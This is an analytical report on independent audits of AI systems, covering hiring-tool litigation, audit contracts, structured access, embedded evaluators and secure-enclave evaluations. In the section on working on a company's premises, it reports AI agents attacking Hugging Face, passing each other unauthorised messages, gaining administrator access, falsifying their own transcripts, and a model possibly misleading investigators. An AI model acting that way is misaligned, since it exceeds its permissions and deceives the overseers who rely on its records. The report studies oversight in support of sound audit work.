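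Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Covered developers will no longer be able to refuse outside audits altogether, but even a shallow audit could be called annual and independent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators now get non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If these practices carry over into the Illinois audits, the contract between developer and auditor could matter as much as the statute.

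The EU gives its regulator more direct access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also demand any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include usage records. A developer that refuses access to the model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's voluntary code of practice also commits developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

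All of these rules apply to the developer, so they don't cover conversations that only a business customer has kept. If the customer used the model for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring or credit decisions, a national regulator could ask it for the conversations, but the rules for those uses don't apply until December 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can give the parties access to records that no law requires anyone to publish. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called *discovery*, and can subpoena outsiders for more. *Mobley v. Workday* is a test of how well this works when a vendor runs the tool and its customers own the data.

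Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring tools and got none of them, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Some rejections came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

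Federal job discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, so Mobley had to argue that it also covers a vendor like Workday. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was the employers' *agent*, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). On this theory, employers delegate some of the work of advancing and rejecting applicants to Workday's software, so Workday can be liable for how the software does it. Mobley still has to prove this theory.

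In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. She reasoned in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that whether the software disadvantages older people is a single question for all of them, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. That is convincing for the recommendations but less so for who got rejected, since the earlier example of employers A and B shows that one tool can have very different effects at different cut-offs.

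The plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. They have had mixed success in getting the evidence:

| Evidence sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Which employers use the AI features | Workday had to provide a list |
| Those employers' applicant data | Workday doesn't have to produce it |
| Workday's own bias tests | Protected by attorney-client privilege |
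| Workday's federal reports on its own workforce | Workday had to produce them |

Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a judge ordered Workday to list the customers that used features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. Workday objected that it had introduced those features after Mobley sued. The plaintiffs received a customer list that October, but in January 2026, two days before their request for class certification was due, they had still not subpoenaed any employer. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers' delay, as well as split custody, therefore helps explain why the evidence was missing.

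The dispute over applicant data depended on Workday's contracts. A party to a federal lawsuit must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control". Under Workday's standard agreement, customers own their data, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that Workday stores each customer's data separately. Favro's *AI Governance* explains that the agreement lets Workday disclose data when the law requires it, but customers can go to court to block disclosure. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled the data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand.

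The plaintiffs subpoenaed employers for the data, but some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday, in turn, pointed to the employers. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

Workday was allowed to keep its bias tests private because its lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company hadn't submitted the results to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up that right by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler disagreed, and Lin upheld her decision in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for defence lawyers, recommends Workday's approach to other companies and advises them to keep privileged tests separate from tests done for regulators.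 A company that follows this advice could learn privately that its tool does badly, then decide whether to commission a public audit.

The protection covers the lawyers' selection and analysis of data, not the raw applicant records, so plaintiffs who get the records from employers can run their own tests. Houston Harbaugh also warns that a company that cites good test results in its defence may have to produce the data behind them. Laws that let courts give credit for bias testing may therefore lead some companies to disclose their tests, mainly those with favourable results.

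Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that claims under California law survived in June, and that in July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes.

Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments:

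- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- The data from discovery contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The first two arguments show how split custody can hurt a plaintiff, who has the burden of proof and loses if the records are never combined. The 15,000 know their own ages, but they can't supply the missing comparison because it also requires results for applicants under 40.

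The third argument is weak because most applications are rejected at any employer. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said its system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. Finding people who were rejected by both groups of employers therefore does little to show whether the features made rejection more likely. Comparing rejection rates by age at the two groups would be much better evidence, though the employers may also differ in other ways.

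Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Discovery can force a reluctant company to produce evidence, but it is too slow and expensive to replace regular audits.

### Would full cooperation be enough?

Sharma and Molamohammadi's claim that no single party could see the whole system, even with full cooperation, would limit what any law or contract could achieve. They describe four problems, which they call *convolutions*:

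- **Evaluation:** bias can arise from the way components interact, so testing each one alone misses it.
- **Attribution:** even after someone finds a disparity, nobody can tell which component caused it.
- **Remediation:** the party with the legal duty to fix the problem may not control the component that needs fixing.
- **Accountability:** no party has both the visibility and the control to ensure that the whole system is fair.

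A hypothetical case shows how far cooperation could solve the first two problems. One vendor's software reads résumés, and another's ranks them. The first program misses the job history of 10 out of 100 applicants from group X and 30 out of 100 from group Y because of how their résumés are laid out. The second rejects anyone without a job history and passes half of the rest. It therefore passes 45 applicants from X and 35 from Y, an impact ratio of 0.78 (35/45).

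If both vendors cooperate, an auditor can rerun the same 200 résumés with a better reader, a more tolerant ranker, or both. Suppose that either change brings the result to 50 passes from each group:

| | Ranker rejects missing histories | Ranker tolerates missing histories |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader misses some histories** | 45 and 35 (ratio 0.78) | 50 and 50 (ratio 1.00) |
| **Reader finds every history** | 50 and 50 (ratio 1.00) | 50 and 50 (ratio 1.00) |

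The auditor has now measured the disparity and traced it to the combination of the two components, so replacing either one would remove it. Three components with two versions each would require eight runs instead of four, which is still manageable for software. The claim that nobody could see enough is therefore wrong for a system like this one.

The auditor can't settle which vendor should pay for the repair, because seeing more of the system doesn't determine who is responsible. The parties can settle it by agreement, and Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that specify who fixes what, by when and at whose expense.

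Their argument is stronger when they point out that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record their settings. If the vendor has deleted last year's ranker, an auditor cannot rerun it, even with everyone's cooperation. Their claim holds for a system whose records are gone, so the parties need to agree on what to keep before they start using the tool.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

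An employer has the most bargaining power before it buys a tool. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their own applicant and scoring data, to the results of any bias tests, and to the vendor's help in lawsuits and regulatory inquiries. Cunningham and Witt add support for audits and notice of changes. A contract that covers the main gaps might include:

| Clause | What it could require | What it prevents |
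|---|---|---|
| Audit cooperation | The vendor gives an auditor of the employer's choice a specified set of records within 30 days | Refusal, delay, or an auditor chosen by the vendor |
| Score retention | The vendor keeps every score, category and cut-off for four years, and the employer can export them at any time | Deletion before the audit |
| Version records | The vendor logs the version and settings behind each result, gives notice of changes, and keeps old versions in working order | A disparity whose cause nobody can trace |
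| Demographic linking | Both parties label each applicant with the same random number and let the auditor match their records | Scores and group records that nobody can join |
| Limits on confidentiality | The vendor can protect its code and weights, but the auditor can publish rates and ratios and report problems to regulators | A non-disclosure agreement that blocks the audit |

The four-year period matches California's rule for employers. A shorter period could work elsewhere, but it should cover at least the year being audited and the time needed to finish the audit.

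Demographic linking needs the most preparation. The employer gives each applicant a random number when the application arrives and sends it to the vendor with the file. The vendor stores the number with the score, and the employer stores it with the applicant's answers about race and sex, where hiring managers can't see them. For the audit, both send their lists to the auditor, who matches the numbers and counts how many people in each group passed. The auditor doesn't need names or résumés, the vendor never receives anyone's race, and the employer receives only the totals. If the parties don't set up the numbers in advance, the auditor has to match people by name or email address, which exposes more personal data and causes more errors.

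Vendors can reasonably object to the cost of serving hundreds of customers with different auditors. A standard export file would address most of this concern, because the vendor would build it only once. The contract could also limit routine audits to one a year and charge the employer for extra work. Keeping old model versions working costs more than keeping scores, so a vendor might agree to do it for a year or two instead of four.

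Privacy is a good reason to restrict what the auditor receives and how long the auditor keeps it. Random numbers don't make the records anonymous, since the employer can still link the records to people, and people in very small groups may be identifiable from the totals. The contract should require the auditor to delete the matched file and should set rules for publishing results on small groups.

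The usual reply to objections about trade secrets is that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites financial auditors, potential buyers of the company, and security testers as examples. It suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The argument is persuasive for auditors, who have a reputation to protect, but less so for an employer that might switch to a competing vendor. The contract can therefore give the auditor access to material that the employer never sees.

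Employers may not want to ask for these rights because, under the reasoning in *Mobley*, a company that can obtain data on demand can also be forced to produce it in court. Favro suggests that companies consider agreements that limit their ability to obtain other parties' data. This is sensible advice for avoiding discovery, but it would make audits harder. CDF Labor Law warns that an employer without records on adverse impact may face an inference that adverse impact occurred. But that inference comes from federal guidelines that the EEOC plans to rescind, so the warning may soon matter less to employers, except in states such as California that have their own record-keeping rules.

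Small employers may also lack the power to change a large vendor's terms. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and few of them could credibly threaten to leave over an audit clause. Governments have more leverage, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they write audit requirements for frontier models into their purchasing rules. The same approach could work for hiring tools. If a state refused to buy tools without audit clauses, vendors might find it simpler to offer those clauses to every customer.

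## Giving auditors controlled access without a copy

A contract that grants an auditor access must also specify the form of access. The vendor could send a copy of its records or model, but it can't reliably get the copy back, and anyone who breaks into the auditor's systems gets it too. *Structured access* means letting the auditor use the model or data under set conditions while the holder keeps possession. The conditions cover what the auditor may ask, where the auditor works, who watches, and which results the auditor may take away. Some conditions can be stricter than others. For example, an auditor at a vendor's office might be allowed to read every score but take away only a page of totals.

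### How the idea developed

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) is mainly about users rather than auditors. Shevlane wanted developers to offer risky models through controlled interfaces instead of publishing the weights, so that people could use a model without being able to copy or alter it.

Andrew Trask and colleagues had described a more general aim in 2020. They called it *structured transparency*, which means letting people use information for an agreed purpose and no other. It has five parts, which would apply to an audit of employer B like this:

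| Part | What it guarantees | In employer B's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can compute with information they can't see | The auditor counts passes without reading anyone's file |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't give away the inputs | The published rates don't reveal any one applicant's score |
| Input verification | The information is genuine | The scores are the ones the tool really gave |
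| Output verification | The computation is the agreed one | The counts come from the agreed formula |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | The vendor can't give itself a second use for the race data |

Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023) later studied what kinds of access outside researchers need, and proposed giving them interfaces with more functions than customers get. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, investigate why it behaves as it does, and retrain it to find out what it could do. This argument is persuasive for dangerous capabilities but less so for concealed behaviour, since the best tools in *AuditBench* only queried the model.

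The 2026 taxonomy by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues adds the information the evaluator gets about the model and the time allowed for the work, both of which the black-, grey- and white-box labels leave out. It also proposes access levels to match the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice.

Four arrangements cover most of what auditors get or ask for:

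| Arrangement | What it reveals | What it hides | Who can interfere | Which half it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Answers from versions that customers can't use, sometimes with probabilities | Real use, training and usually the weights | The developer can swap the model or log the questions | The model |
| Visit to the premises | The records and staff that the company makes available | Anything outside the agreed scope | The company chooses the records and may redact the report | Whatever the host holds |
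| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, monitoring and daily practice | Records that only customers keep | The company sets the terms and can end the arrangement | Whatever the host holds |
| Auditor's code sent to the data | Approved results | Individual records | The holder can refuse the code or run it on altered records | Whichever half is stored there |

### A research interface with extra permissions

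The developer gives the evaluator an account, keeps the model version unchanged, turns off some or all safeguards, and raises the query limit. The evaluator then sends queries from its own office, and the developer's computers return the answers.

Some interfaces also return the probability of each possible next word. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that this can save many queries. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 30% of the time. Asking it 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while a single query that returns the probability gives the exact figure. The probabilities help less with models that reason at length before answering, because the answer depends on reasoning that varies between attempts. Developers have a reason to withhold the probabilities,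 since competitors can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

The evaluator has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the equivalents with the roles reversed. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when neither overlap is empty:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

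An evaluator may need a model without safeguards, which the developer would rather not expose. The developer may want to read the evaluator's queries to check for misuse, while the evaluator wants to keep its test questions out of the next model's training data. With an ordinary API, the developer can read the questions because they pass through its computers. Partly for this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

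The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one that customers will get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would disclose nothing about how the model works. A dishonest developer could still attach a version's ID to a different model.

### Working on the company's premises

An auditor who needs internal records can examine them at the company's offices. The two sides agree on the questions, the auditor requests records and interviews staff there, and the company reviews the draft before publication.

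The outside investigation of OpenAI in 2026 followed this pattern. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms that Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Their seven questions included which models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Another, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

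OpenAI also chose the period the outside report covered, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May and gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters on 19 July. Both events fell outside the period, so the report is good evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, but not about how long OpenAI had overlooked the problem.

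OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted it from research access, so the investigators couldn't query it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. There was a sound security reason for these restrictions, but they prevented the investigators from running experiments on the model most responsible.

The records arrived in stages. The most important were transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning:

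| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant agent activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The investigators discovered the gap by checking their transcripts against a separate copy of the messages that agents had sent each other. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced 25%, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. It then supplied the larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in that set, though for six of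 them they couldn't find the action that produced the message.

Other auditors can use the same method whenever two sets of records overlap. In hiring, an auditor could draw 100 applications at random from the employer's inbox and look for each one in the vendor's list of scores. If the vendor had left out a tenth of the applicants, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

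The fuller records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but the original plan allowed only two days, and a report written after those two days would have missed the falsification.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators also relied on OpenAI's models to analyse them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's machines would have reduced this risk without sending the records elsewhere, though that model might have analysed them less well.

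OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Every audit with a redaction clause should include such a statement because it lets the auditor warn readers about a disputed redaction.

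Readers of a published report can't see what the auditor decided not to write. The investigators acknowledged that they knew a report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. As one remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends publishing a redacted version but giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone other than the company's managers could then judge whether the cuts were fair.

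### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with access close to an employee's, and can follow a model through training instead of testing it only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is an evaluation organisation that has been preparing for this kind of work. But the argument is strong here, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model, and an evaluator who waited for a release would never have received it.

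Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. For example, if a developer claims that it monitors all of its internal agents, an embedded evaluator could compare the list of running agents with the monitoring logs and count any agents missing from the logs.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level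 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

### Depth against independence

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid offending it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets justifies removing a training method from a report, but not softening the report's conclusions.

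The month before, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. It also says developers shouldn't own evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. The letter asks each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator.

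Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Which end is better depends on what the auditor needs to find out. In their experiments, access to a model's internals barely improved estimates of the parity gap, so an auditor of a hiring tool would gain little by giving up independence for that access. But METR's employee needed access to Anthropic's systems to find the setting that disabled much of the company's agent monitoring.

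Companies can have both embedded and outside auditors. Embedded evaluators could investigate what only insiders can see, while outsiders repeat whatever tests they can run through an API. If the two groups disagree about the same model, readers would at least know that something needs explaining. The arrangement would be stronger if the company couldn't choose the evaluators or end their access early, which probably requires a law.

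### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU already has such a law for research on large online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. A regulator, not the platform, decides which researchers get access to non-public data:

1. A researcher applies to the national regulator with a project on a *systemic risk*, such as a threat to elections, children or fundamental rights.
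2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding, can protect the data, and will publish the results free of charge.
3. The regulator sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
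4. The regulator decides, and can require the researcher to work in a secure environment.

This route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so researchers have had little time to finish studies using it. The Commission is further along in enforcing a simpler duty, to let researchers collect data that is already public. It reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, and in December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including one concerning researchers' access. A right of access may therefore have little effect until a regulator is willing to punish a refusal.

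A chatbot doesn't fall under the article just because it is popular. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it as a search engine. The list of designated services can change, so anyone planning a request will need the current version. The act can also apply to a chatbot through the platform that hosts it. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had handled the risks of its chatbot, Grok.

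Under Article 40, a regulator could also require LinkedIn to share relevant data on its users in the EU, because LinkedIn is a designated platform and discrimination is one of the risks that researchers can study. This qualifies Sharma and Molamohammadi's claim that platforms such as LinkedIn have no obligation to share applicant data. But a commercial audit firm wouldn't count as a researcher, and most vendors of hiring tools are too small to be covered or aren't platforms. The article is better suited to studying a whole market than to a yearly audit of one employer.

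### Sending the auditor's code to the data

An auditor can also get results without seeing the records. The holder first publishes a description of its data and a fake sample in the same format. The auditor writes the analysis code and tests it on the sample. The holder's staff read the code, run it on the real records if they approve it, and check the output before releasing it. OpenMined, a non-profit that Trask founded, develops free software called PySyft for this purpose.

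Controlled access could help with the conversations that developers won't share. An outside evaluator could send OpenAI its own program for grading replies and get back only the rate of each kind of failure. The evaluator, rather than OpenAI, would then decide how replies are graded, though OpenAI would still choose which conversations to run the program on.

Approved totals can still reveal personal information. Suppose an auditor asks how many group Y applicants passed at employer B and gets 12, then asks for the same count without applicants from one small town and gets 11. If only one group Y applicant lived there, the auditor knows that this person passed. The holder therefore has to consider each result together with all the earlier ones.

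Requiring approval also gives the holder a pretext for refusing analyses that could embarrass it. A vendor could reject any analysis that broke results down by race and cite privacy each time. If the auditor could publish a list of refused requests, readers could judge whether the reasons were genuine.

One difficulty remains for employer B's audit. The code can read only the records stored where it runs, but the scores and the group records are stored in different places. To match them, one party would have to send its records to the other's computers, or both would have to send theirs to a machine that neither could look inside.

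## Running the audit inside a secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Companies use enclaves to process confidential data on rented computers without trusting the cloud company that runs them. Two organisations that distrust each other can also share an enclave. Each sends its secrets to the enclave, which runs a program both have approved and releases only the result.

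### The mutual privacy problem

An enclave is one answer to the mutual privacy problem described earlier, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. In the notation of Bucknall and colleagues, where P is what a side wants to keep private and R is what it requires, P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

Evaluators have reasons to hide their methods as well as their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose software recognised official emissions tests from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the car's emission controls worked. They suspect Volkswagen couldn't have written it without knowing the test procedure in detail.

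To calculate the impact ratio in employer B's audit, the vendor would need the applicants' race and sex, and the employer would need the vendor's scores. Each needs the other's records only to get the ratio. If someone else did the calculation, the vendor would no longer require the race and sex records, the employer would no longer require the scores, and both overlaps would be empty. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything, although they expect model owners to resist giving up that much control. In an enclave, a machine does the calculation instead of the intermediary.

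### How an enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how people can trust a machine they can't look inside:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, which it uses to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
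2. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer calculates a *hash* of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one character.
4. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. This is *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which software the enclave is running. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so that people can encrypt data for that enclave alone.
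5. A hash doesn't reveal what the software does. The programmers therefore publish the source code and arrange for it to produce an identical file every time someone builds it. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes.
6. Before sending any data, each party checks the signature and the hashes. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, which shows that the report is new. If anything fails to match, the party sends nothing.

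Attestation identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the software allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after it passed the check and change the program. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems that don't support remote logins, keyboards or screens.

The lowest layers of software come from the chip maker, which doesn't publish the source code, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are identical for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against a particular customer.

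An enclave that protects data from the cloud company can also protect two parties' data from each other if both approve the program it runs. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could start an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs who has more, and erases everything. Both would check the attestation before entering their numbers.

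### Seven steps, with some of the code hidden

Real evaluations are harder than the millionaires' puzzle because the code can be secret too. A developer may not want to reveal how its model runs, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades answers, but neither can safely approve code it hasn't read.

Trask and colleagues propose restricting what the hidden code can do. Even a secret program consists of basic operations that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The parties agree on a list of public functions that can't send data out of the enclave, and software checks that the hidden parts call nothing else. Even without knowing how the model works, the evaluator then knows that its code can't copy the test questions to the developer.

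The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and code, the evaluator prepares the test questions and grading code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this gives is the ability to turn the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a fake version of its model or test, which the other can use while writing code.
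5. Each uploads its real assets and its code, with any secret parts hidden. Nothing runs yet.
6. Each reads the visible parts of the other's code, checks the proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and gives or refuses approval.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

Who receives the result matters for security, because hidden code that can't open a network connection could still encode a secret in the output, for instance in the last digits of a score. Rounding the results and limiting their number would make this harder.

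### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public language model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so the trial used no real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and writing, reviewing and approving the code took nearly all the rest. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

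The 2026 pilots protected real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilots for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

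According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilots are evidence that two organisations can follow the procedure, but not about how safe the model is. Most of the people who wrote the report work for Google or OpenMined, which supplied the model, the cloud and the software.

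Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the pilots. Rewriting Gemini to use only public functions would have been too much work, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because doing so requires Google's private signing keys. The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

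These gaps are more serious together. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against them. In the pilots, the cloud company also owned the model, and the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from it. The same company had written code that the evaluators couldn't read, and it confirmed that the enclave was genuine.

The evaluators were still better off than if they had sent prompts through an API and relied on a promise not to log them. Prompts often leak into training data by accident, which is much less likely when they are encrypted and the developer's staff never handle them. The pilots offer weaker protection against a developer that tries to cheat. Using another company's cloud would help. The 2024 trial did this, running on Microsoft's cloud and relying on Microsoft and NVIDIA for attestation.

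A drawback of hiding the test from the developer is that the developer can't point out mistakes in it. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach (quoted in Bucknall et al.). An evaluator could get some of this help by discussing its methods in general terms and hiding only the questions.

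### What an enclave costs

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% and cite a blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. The post explains why the overhead should be small but doesn't give that figure. The figure appears in Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024), an early summary of a benchmark that the 2024 pilot team cited.

The final version of *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) raised its estimate of the enclave's overhead to below 7% for most queries, with an average below 9%. On the H100, the type of chip used in both pilots, the enclave slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by 6.9% and one with 14 billion by 4.6%, but had almost no effect on one with 70 billion. The delay comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics chip. Larger models spend a greater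 share of their time computing, so this delay affects them less.

A slowdown of 5% or 9% would hardly matter to an auditor. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Model size is another limit. The 2026 pilots used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues have yet to test the procedure on a group of connected enclaves.

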